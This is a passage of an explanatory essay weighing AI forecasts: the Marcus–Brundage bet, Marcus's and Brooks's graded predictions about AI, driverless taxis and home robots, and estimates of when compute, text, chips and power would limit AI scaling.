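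In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*. On 31 August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) objected that this was the old forecast with the date quietly pushed back two years, and said that Musk had not answered his $1 million offer on either occasion.

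Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes, because even $10 million would make no difference to one of the richest people in the world. Marcus's offers are better evidence of his own confidence, because they would have cost him a significant sum if he had lost. His complaint about the moving date also seems fair, since a forecaster who keeps extending a deadline without counting the earlier miss can never lose.

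### The bet with Brundage

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. They published their terms on 30 December in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

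Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, and Marcus breaks even at about 9%. By taking the bet, Marcus showed only that he gave himself at least a 9% chance, and the published terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Brundage needed to be very confident, and he apparently was, since he predicted in 2025 that AI would be "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

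However, both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, $20,000 from Brundage and $2,000 from Marcus, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. If Brundage thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's chosen charity as at his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him the equivalent of $400. The ratio is still ten to one, so his break-even probability is still 91%, but the stakes are a fifth as large as they look. The main stake for both men is probably reputation.

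In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, his side of the bet had an expected loss of about $16,300 at face value. The forecast predates any 2026 results, so it is a poor guide to his chances now.

On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which is essentially the condition in his 2022 offer to Musk. They thought Marcus would very probably beat Brundage but would have lost to Musk if Musk had accepted. The Brundage bet has an earlier deadline and includes much harder tasks.

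### The ten tasks in 2026

Four of the tasks come from the offer to Musk. Marcus and Brundage left out the cooking task and all other physical tasks, and added several that only exceptional people can do.

| Task | What judges can check | What depends on taste or interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Answers about plot and characters | Knowing when to laugh |
| Understand a new novel | Answers about plot and characters | Points that go beyond the literal text |
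| Write short biographies and obituaries | Invented facts | Whether they are as good as those in the *New York Times* |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Progress in unfamiliar games | What counts as "the basics" |
| Write legal briefs | Invented cases | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Bugs that turn up in testing | How often is "reliably" |
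| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | How much a human helped | Almost everything else |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | How much a human helped | Almost everything else |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Whether the discovery holds up | Whether it is "paradigm-shifting" |
| Translate published proofs into a form a computer can check | Success on 20 papers out of 20 | Very little |

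In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The bet uses a different standard. Judges whom both men agree on are to decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost. The terms suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, but ten separate systems built for one task each would not count.

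Marcus's zero is hardest to defend on the task of translating proofs. By September, OpenAI had published Lean proofs of ten new mathematical results. Writing a new proof in Lean isn't quite the same as translating any published one, and the pass mark is severe, since an AI that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 (0.95^20). But the test is considerably easier than it sounds, because it uses only proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics or require a limited amount of reading beyond them. It would be surprising if the best systems of late 2026 were far from passing.

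AI may also have been able to pass the reading task for some time. In her yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, the researcher Jessica Taylor judged that AI could "perhaps" do it by the end of 2025, but that it could not do any four of the ten tasks. The film task requires much the same understanding from pictures and sound.

The biographies, briefs and code all depend on reliability. The legal task looks within reach, because AI can search a case database itself to catch invented cases. Bug-free code is harder to judge, because testing can find bugs but usually can't prove that none remain. In April 2026, according to YesPress, Marcus himself called Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM". An advance that large makes it harder to believe that AI is nowhere near passing the code task, though a very useful coding agent can still write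 bugs.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best candidates for a Nobel-calibre discovery, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the bet's terms require a "scientific" discovery. A judge would also have to decide whether settling a famous old question counts as paradigm-shifting, and whether Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis exceeded the "little" human involvement allowed.

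Judges will probably disagree most about the books and the screenplays. They could reduce the problem by mixing AI manuscripts with shortlisted human ones and asking experienced readers to rate them blind, but the terms don't require this. Pulitzer-calibre non-fiction tends to draw on interviews and archives, so the book task may require more contact with the physical world than Marcus and Brundage intended.

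The outcome could easily depend on the three tasks with the vaguest standards, which are the book, the screenplay and the discovery. Suppose AI is certain to do the other seven by the end of 2027. Brundage then needs it to do just one of these three. If their outcomes are independent, AI needs about a 55% chance at each to give him the 91% chance of winning he needs to break even (1 − 0.45³ ≈ 0.91). The outcomes are probably correlated, which raises the chance required at each task, and a failure on any of the seven would raise it much more.

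In a links round-up reproduced on the wiki page *Miles Brundage*, Scott Alexander agreed with Besiroglu that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Alexander wrote that Marcus's public statements sound as if modern AI is mostly hype, but the bet is about whether it will produce prize-winning work. He worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall just short on the book, and that Marcus would then claim a victory over the optimists. Under the rules, Brundage would still win if AI failed at both the book and the screenplay but did everything else. Alexander's main objection is still a good one, because Marcus would win if AI had seven successes, far more than his 2022 essay would lead a reader to expect. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

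### Marking his own predictions

Marcus also publishes yearly predictions and grades them himself. He wrote that all seven of his main predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, graded the same predictions and gave him 3.25 out of seven.

| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
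| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 |

Habryka allowed that a score of four, or at a stretch five, could be defensible. He disagreed most sharply with Marcus over the second prediction. Marcus said that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick when most people thought it was imminent, and that it did not appear. Marcus deserves some credit, since forecasters in January 2024 had put the chance of its release that year at 76%. Habryka read "no massive advance" as the actual prediction, and thought that reasoning models such as o1 and o3 were the biggest advance in years. Both readings are possible. With written resolution criteria, the two would have had to choose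 one in advance.

Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. If high confidence means 95%, he should have expected about 16, so by his own count he was very well calibrated. But most of the predictions were fairly safe. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", including copyright lawsuits, modest profits and light regulation in the United States. Three of those nine were that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would persist, which is nearly a single prediction.

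Marcus's seven predictions for GPT-5 were the ones he had made for GPT-4 in 2022. He explained that he had searched for "GPT-4" and replaced it with "GPT-5". If the same list of flaws can be accurate for both models, it can't measure how much better GPT-5 is.

Some outside graders have credited Marcus with correct predictions. Taylor marked as correct his prediction that no system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks in 2025. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt reviewed 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter and reached the conclusion in the title. That tally could overstate his accuracy, though, because a safe claim repeated in fifty posts may count fifty times. Marcus also admits some errors. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding.

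### Right about AGI, wrong about the pace

Marcus's most prominent yearly prediction is that AGI will not arrive that year. He has been right every time, but so has almost everyone else. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* put the chance at 3%. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 would have made the same prediction for 2026 as Marcus.

If a sceptic gives AGI a 0.5% chance of arriving in a given year and an enthusiast gives it 5%, a year without AGI favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of 99.5/95, or about 1.05. After four such years the ratio is only about 1.2, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If they also forecast whether AI will pass some difficult test within the year, and the sceptic says 10% and the enthusiast 60%, a pass favours the enthusiast by a ratio of 6. A sceptic who was right about AGI four years in a row but wrong about the test once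 would therefore deserve less trust than at the start.

In 2024, for example, an enthusiast whose forecast appears in Taylor's review gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the forecast counts as a failure. OpenAI released its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A sceptic who had bet against the enthusiast would have won, even though the enthusiast had the better idea of how fast AI was improving.

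This also helps reconcile Taylor's finding that most of the predictions about 2025 in her sample overestimated AI with Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated it. Taylor notes that people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. A dramatic event can fail to happen by the predicted date in the same year that AI improves faster than typical forecasters expect.

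### The strongest case for Marcus

Marcus was arguing against a view that people actually held. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (quoted by Marcus in Fortune, 2025). By the end of 2024 even Sutskever was saying that the field had to look for something new. If "pure scaling" means making models bigger and training them on more text, Marcus was probably right that it would not be enough.

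Marcus also seems to have been right about what language models lacked. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared them to the fast, reflexive part of human thought and classical AI to the slow, deliberate part, and said AI should combine the two. Reasoning models did add something like deliberation, and they improved greatly as a result. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the gains from longer thinking a second scaling law. But the laboratories added deliberation mostly by training the same kind of neural network to work through problems in steps, so Marcus seems to have been mostly wrong about how hard this would be without a new kind of system.

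His best remaining argument concerns reliability. In September 2026, he listed things that people can usually do and machines still struggle with, starting with not making things up. A high average score can hide this problem, because errors accumulate over a long piece of work. If an AI invents 1% of the cases it cites, only 74% of its briefs with 30 citations will be free of invented cases (0.99^30). For 99% of those briefs to have none, it can invent no more than about one case in 3,000.

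An AI can therefore improve rapidly on tests and still be unsafe to use unsupervised for work in which a single error could do serious damage. That would limit its usefulness, but progress would have leveled off only if the error rate had stopped falling. The Brundage bet can't show whether it has, because the judges will assess what AI can do at the end of 2027, not how quickly it got there.

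## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions about driverless cars and robots

People who doubted that machines would soon drive cars or do housework have a much better record than people who doubted language models. The best documented of them is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who entered AI as a graduate student in 1976 and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published three tables of predictions, covering driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to grade them every January until 2050, when he would be 95. The dates take three forms:

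- "No earlier than 2022" is right if the event does not happen before 2022.
- "By 2022" is right if the event has happened by then.
- "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050.

In *predictions scorecard 2023 january 01*, Brooks counted 14 predictions as right, one as too pessimistic and one as too optimistic. His latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, gives no overall total. In it he settled seven more predictions ahead of time. He counted six as right and admitted that he had been too optimistic in expecting weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. That leaves 19 open, none of them dated before 2030.

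### One-sided forecasts

Of the 53 dates in Brooks's three tables, 36 are marked "no earlier than", six "not in my lifetime" and ten "by", and one is a bare year. The first two kinds, about four-fifths of the total, can be wrong only if something happens too soon. A "no earlier than" prediction is scored the same whether the machine arrives exactly on the date he named or never arrives.

Brooks's "by" dates are a fairer test of his timing. Eight of the ten can be judged so far, and six came true on time. But three of those six were about academics and journalists starting to discuss the limits of deep learning, and one of the three had already come true when he published it.

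A forecaster can make a "no earlier than" prediction safe by choosing an early date. If an event has an 8% chance of happening each year, a prediction that it won't happen within one year has a 92% chance of being right, but the same prediction for ten years has only a 43% chance (0.92^10). A prediction with a later date is bolder, but nobody can mark it correct until that date comes.

Such a forecast is most useful when other people expect the event sooner, as many did with driverless cars in 2018. Brooks had collected about twenty forecasts by executives of car makers, suppliers and taxi companies, all made by March 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of the 20 target dates had passed and nobody had met any of them. His count of the forecasts has varied between 20 and 23, and he decides what counts as driverless, but the executives were clearly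 far too optimistic.

Brooks gave no probabilities, but suppose he had put the chance of a driverless taxi service before 2022 at 10% and an optimist had put it at 70%. If none appeared, the likelihood ratio would be 90/30, or 3 to 1 in Brooks's favour.

### Driverless taxis

Brooks predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major American city would come no earlier than 2022, even if it had fixed stops and ran only at certain hours in good weather. (His scorecards since 2023 give the date as 2021, probably a copying error.) Ford was aiming for 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) reported that Tesla had none.

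By then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had opened a public service with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks refused to count it because employees oversaw the cars remotely and Waymo would not say whether each employee oversaw more than one car.

The history of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, partly supports Brooks's strictness. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive said that many of the requests for help resolved themselves, and that staff were assisting a car 2% to 4% of the time. Brooks (2024) wrote that he was embarrassed, having taken almost forty Cruise rides in 2023 believing the cars were driving themselves. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later closed the business.

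Brooks's forecast for a more flexible service is harder to defend. He said a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking himself wrong, for achievements that look like what he predicted but, in his view, aren't.

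Brooks has some good arguments for not counting Waymo's cars as driverless. Waymo's remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars blocked junctions while waiting for staff to confirm that they could proceed. Brooks had also written in January 2019, before the Chandler service opened to the public, that a driverless car must have nobody operating it remotely, so he did not invent the rule to save his forecast. But Waymo's staff advise the car instead of steering it, and the passenger gets a taxi ride with nobody at the wheel. An independent judge could reasonably have marked the 2032 forecast as too pessimistic.

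Brooks's forecast about scale looks much safer. He predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. For this forecast, he now agrees to count services like Waymo's. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025. In November 2026, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported 13 operating areas, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported 15. One area can contain several big cities, as the Phoenix area does, but Waymo would still have to expand very quickly to reach 50 cities before 2028.

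Waymo's service is nonetheless substantial, with more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo has done less well on freeways. It recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026). On 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. One had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, and issued another recall over cars that had entered closed lanes (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026). The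 number of areas Waymo serves more than doubled in the same year, so this looks like a setback on freeways rather than a plateau in driverless taxis.

### The Carmack–Atwood bet

The programmer John Carmack has bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming website Stack Overflow, that fully self-driving cars will be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. The loser will give $10,000, possibly adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood defines "major cities" as any of the ten most populous in the United States. The cars must meet level 5 on the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation.

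A level 4 car needs no human to take over but may be limited to certain areas and weather, while a level 5 car has no such limits. If the bet had required only level 4, Carmack could make a good case that he had already won, because Waymo operates in Los Angeles and Phoenix. But the bet requires level 5, and Atwood is probably the favourite because in January 2026 Brooks knew of no company that claimed to have reached that level.

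If a company claims level 5 in 2029, the bet will be hard to judge. Nobody can test a car in all conditions, so a judge would have to trust the manufacturer or wait for a failure. The terms excuse failures in "natural disasters or emergencies", and the two men could easily disagree about whether a city-wide power cut is an emergency. The terms also require "zero human attention or interaction" during the journey, but don't specify whether remote staff may help. Atwood's post doesn't name a judge.

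At the end of 2020, George Hotz's company Comma.ai offered Musk a similar bet of $10,000 that Tesla would not reach level 5 in 2021. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Autopilot vs Openpilot* (2021), Musk replied that Tesla's system would be much safer than an average driver that year, but that he "can't speak for regulators". His reply replaced level 5 with a different measure and gave him an excuse if he missed it.

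### Robots in homes

In 2018 Brooks predicted how soon a robot might be able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He gave 2026 as the earliest date for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. As of July 2026, he knew of no such demonstration. For comparison, he cites the head of a humanoid robot company, who said humanoids would be in 10% of American households by 2030.

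Brooks now thinks his 2030 and 2035 dates are "in real danger", by which he means the robots will come later. Under his own rules, a later arrival can't make either forecast wrong. But his comment suggests that he thought of the dates as estimates of when the products would arrive, and they may turn out to be poor estimates.

Brooks writes that humanoids grasp things painfully slowly, that people control them remotely in live demonstrations, that their batteries last for minutes, and that they can hurt someone if they fall. He has decades of experience, but he also has a commercial interest in this view because he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots. Marcus cited him in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* when forecasting that home humanoids would be all demonstration and very little product that year.

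Factories are easier for robots than homes because the work is more uniform. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is real progress, but at that rate a robot handling 100 parts an hour would fail four times an hour. The result is also little evidence of how well robots can handle stairs.

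### Language models

Brooks did worse on language models than his marks suggest. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, since they became famous in 2023 and rest on a paper from June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

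The mark is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning. A reader called Yann objected in 2018 that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks answered that the techniques would stay, but AI would have a new "poster child". Language models fit that answer but not the wording of his table.

Brooks was stricter about his prediction that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns. He marked it as too optimistic because language models had no lasting memory of their own. Commercial chatbots could by then save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations, so a more lenient judge might have called the prediction correct.

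His worst misjudgement came outside the tables, in January 2021, when he endorsed a comparison of GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used an improved version of GPT-3. By 2026 Brooks was praising the rapid progress of AI coding assistants, though he called their field narrow.

At the start of 2024, Brooks also warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Almost three years later, it has not come. The warning can't count against him because he said only that it might happen and gave no date. His tables were supposed to improve on this kind of forecast.

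### Why cars and robots took longer

Brooks's explanation is that people confuse the speed of research with the much slower speed of deployment. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware even longer. A German team's van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987. Almost forty years later, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

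Safety and the law also delay driverless cars, as the journalist Tim Lee argued in an earlier bet with the writer Ryan Avent, according to National Review. A human driver who causes a crash usually pays no more than their insurance covers, but a car manufacturer could lose far more. A regulator can also take a whole fleet off the freeway at once, as California did.

But deployment explains only part of the delay. In 2021 Brooks acknowledged that fairly common driving situations had held the cars back before the deployment problems he had worried about arose. He had also expected cities to give driverless cars their own lanes and districts. Hardly anyone tried this, so he was right that there would be no dedicated lane before 2021, but wrong about how the technology would develop. Regulation explains even less about the delay in home robots, since no regulator prevents engineers from demonstrating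 a robot that can climb a step in a laboratory.

Physical technologies can spread quickly, even when they are as expensive, dangerous and heavily regulated as rockets. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had flown 46 times when Brooks made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of about 38% a year that he says he did not foresee. Solar power also grew quickly. But a rocket flies a planned route from a prepared pad and a solar panel does one thing, while a car or a home robot keeps meeting situations that nobody planned for. The variety of these situations, combined with the consequences of a single mistake, probably explains the delays in driverless cars and robots better than hardware alone.

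Brooks's caution about adoption served him well with electric cars. He predicted that they would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. In January 2023 he began to worry that this was too pessimistic, because sales had grown by 68% in a year, a rate that would raise their share from 6% to 28% by 2025. The actual share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, Brooks replied that thinking so was the "this time is different" mistake. Yet ChatGPT reached a mass audience within months, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-year rule for software. Neither Brooks's rule nor Caplan's base rate for overhyped technologies includes a way to recognise an exception.

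## Forecasts that data, chips, power or money would run out

Brooks and Caplan reasoned from how earlier technologies had turned out. Another way to forecast a plateau is to estimate when the supply of inputs such as chips, electricity, text and money will no longer keep pace with AI development.

The date when a resource will run out can be calculated from the amount in use today, its growth rate and a limit. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. It passes $100 billion after ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If nobody can spend more than $100 billion on one run, the tripling has to end by then.

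When costs triple every year, the date depends little on the limit. Raising the limit from $100 billion to $1 trillion lets the tripling last only 2.1 years longer. The growth rate matters more: if the cost doubles every year instead, it reaches $100 billion in 6.6 years. Both calculations give the latest date by which growth must slow, but spending could still rise after that, and AI could keep improving.

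### A trend that had to break

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, applied this method to computing power for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They started from OpenAI's finding that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. On that trend, a single run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026.

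If the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner, since by December 2025 one training run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser had only a rough estimate of the chip supply, but a tenfold error would have moved the date by only a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

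The forecasts that growth in training compute would slow were right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for the leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. Had the earlier trend continued, the largest run when Grok 4 was released in July 2025 would have used nearly a thousand times as much. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also found slower growth at the start of this decade.

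But anyone who had bet on this basis that AI would stop improving would have lost, because growth of fivefold a year still multiplies training compute by 625 in four years. Lohn and Musser themselves expected progress to continue through better algorithms and hardware, and through systems built for one task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and needed little computing. Their prediction about single-task systems did less well, since the laboratories kept building more capable general models. They also suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months later.

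### The moving date for running out of text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues made a similar forecast for text in *Will we run out of data?* (October 2022). One of them, Besiroglu, still had an open bet on slow AI progress. They estimated that the world had about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news, code and filtered web pages, and that this stock grew by 4–5% a year. The largest training sets already held 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year. Their central estimate was that models would use up the high-quality text in 2024, and their summary gave the date as "likely before 2026". They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

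In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* revised the group's earlier forecast. It estimated the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens, or about 240 trillion words, and gave an 80% chance that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date. Two findings explained most of the change. Carefully filtered web pages were better training material than collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

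The expected date had moved by four years in less than two. Epoch AI stated the old date next to the new one and explained the difference, which Musk did not do with his forecasts of superhuman AI. The 2022 paper had listed better filtering among the developments that could prove it wrong, but it had not listed repeated use of the same text.

An error in the limit changed the forecast date much more here than it would have for Lohn and Musser. A limit 25 times higher than expected would have delayed their dates by only 16 months, because they assumed that computing doubled every 3.4 months. Training sets were doubling about every 16 months, so the same error would have delayed the date by around six years. The actual revision was smaller because the growth estimate changed too.

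The new date also depends on commercial decisions. Companies often train a fairly small model on far more text than is efficient for training alone, because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that the text would last until 2027 if companies used five times the efficient ratio of text to model size, but only until 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio. A bet on the date would be hard to settle because leading laboratories seldom reveal what they train on.

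### Four limits on growth to 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as many operations as for GPT-4, and is the size runs would reach if training compute kept growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Epoch AI reached this conclusion by estimating the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

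| Constraint | Main difficulty | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Grids and power stations take years to expand | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | Capacity for packaging chips and making fast memory | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | How much images and video can add to text | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | Delays as chips wait for one another's results | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

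Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. Training is a long series of steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Beyond a certain point, adding chips no longer shortens the series, so a big enough model could not finish training within nine months at any price.

Power was likely to be the tightest constraint. Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. The study projected that chips would become four times as efficient, that simpler arithmetic would double that gain, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or some 6 gigawatts.

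On the supply side, the study projected that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. It assumed that the largest company would control a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one run, which gives 8 gigawatts. That leaves little margin, and the 80% looks generous. Epoch AI later found that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. If the company used only a third of its share for the run, it would have 3.3 gigawatts, though it could move chips from other work during the run.

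The forecast has held up so far. The largest training runs in August 2024 used about 5×10^25 operations. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs would have used less than 2×10^26 by the time of Grok 4, but training Grok 4 took 5×10^26. Training compute now needs to grow just under threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2×10^29 by the end of 2030.

Growth in the scale of training runs may well slow to about threefold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, but a run of more than nine months makes little sense when better chips and methods keep arriving. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027. Without the contribution from longer runs, growth of fivefold a year would fall to about 2.9-fold (5^(2/3)), unless companies make up the difference with more chips.

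### How developers got around the shortage of text

A shortage of one input makes AI capability level off only if developers can't replace it with another. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that they mostly can't and forecast that AI would run into limits "quite soon", without giving a date or a threshold. It said that once models had read nearly everything, more computing and better algorithms would make them faster but not better. Programs could generate their own experience in Go or chess, it argued, but only because a computer can simulate those games perfectly. One commenter replied that it must be possible to learn from far less data than language models use, because people do.

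Mathematics and programming turned out to be more like Go than the post suggested, because developers can use computing power to produce material for models to learn from without people having to write it. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it try each one many times, and train it to favour whatever worked. A model that solves a problem on only 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.95^100). Developers can also save the correct solutions as synthetic data (training material written by a model) to train the next model.

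Developers also let models use more computing while answering. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the resulting shift away from larger pre-training runs. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. But GPT-4.5, a very large pre-trained model, had disappointed people in February 2025, and OpenAI did not make GPT-5 that large.

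Capability did not level off as a result. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, its top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Progress on this measure sped up while insiders were saying that pre-training had stopped producing gains.

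More efficient algorithms ease every constraint. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Part of that drop comes from models learning more from the same text.

Forecasters anticipated some of these substitutes. All of them mentioned better algorithms, though Lohn and Musser doubted that these would be enough. From 2012 to 2018, better algorithms cut the computing needed for one image-recognition task by a factor of 25, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000. Villalobos and colleagues mentioned synthetic data in 2022 but were unsure whether it would be useful or affordable. By 2024 Epoch AI thought it worked reliably only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, but expected the growing shortage of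 text to attract enough investment to extend it to other areas.

Hardly anyone foresaw how much models would improve by using more computing power when answering questions. In 2022 Lohn and Musser described running a trained model as much simpler than training one, and as typically needing fewer special chips. The August 2024 study came closest to predicting the improvement. It cited evidence that letting a model reason step by step, at ten times the running cost, improved its answers as much as ten times the training compute would. But it used this evidence only to estimate the cost of producing synthetic data. OpenAI released its first reasoning model the following month.

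The 2022 papers listed several of the right substitutes, but only as caveats. Neither gave a probability for them, so readers could not tell whether the chance of avoiding a slowdown was 10% or 90%.

### Chips, power and money in late 2026

Most of these substitutes replace text with computing, so the supply of chips and electricity matters more. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google chips it shipped, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

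If the stated measure is the growth of chip sales, a fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth that lasts more than two years is a plateau by the definition used for bets. A sceptic who bet on that measure in 2023 could reasonably have claimed the money, but would have lost any bet on capability.

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long if the world's supply of AI computing grows only 2.5-fold. The leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. At those growth rates, OpenAI's share would double every year and reach 100% in about three years, so its growth would have to slow before then.

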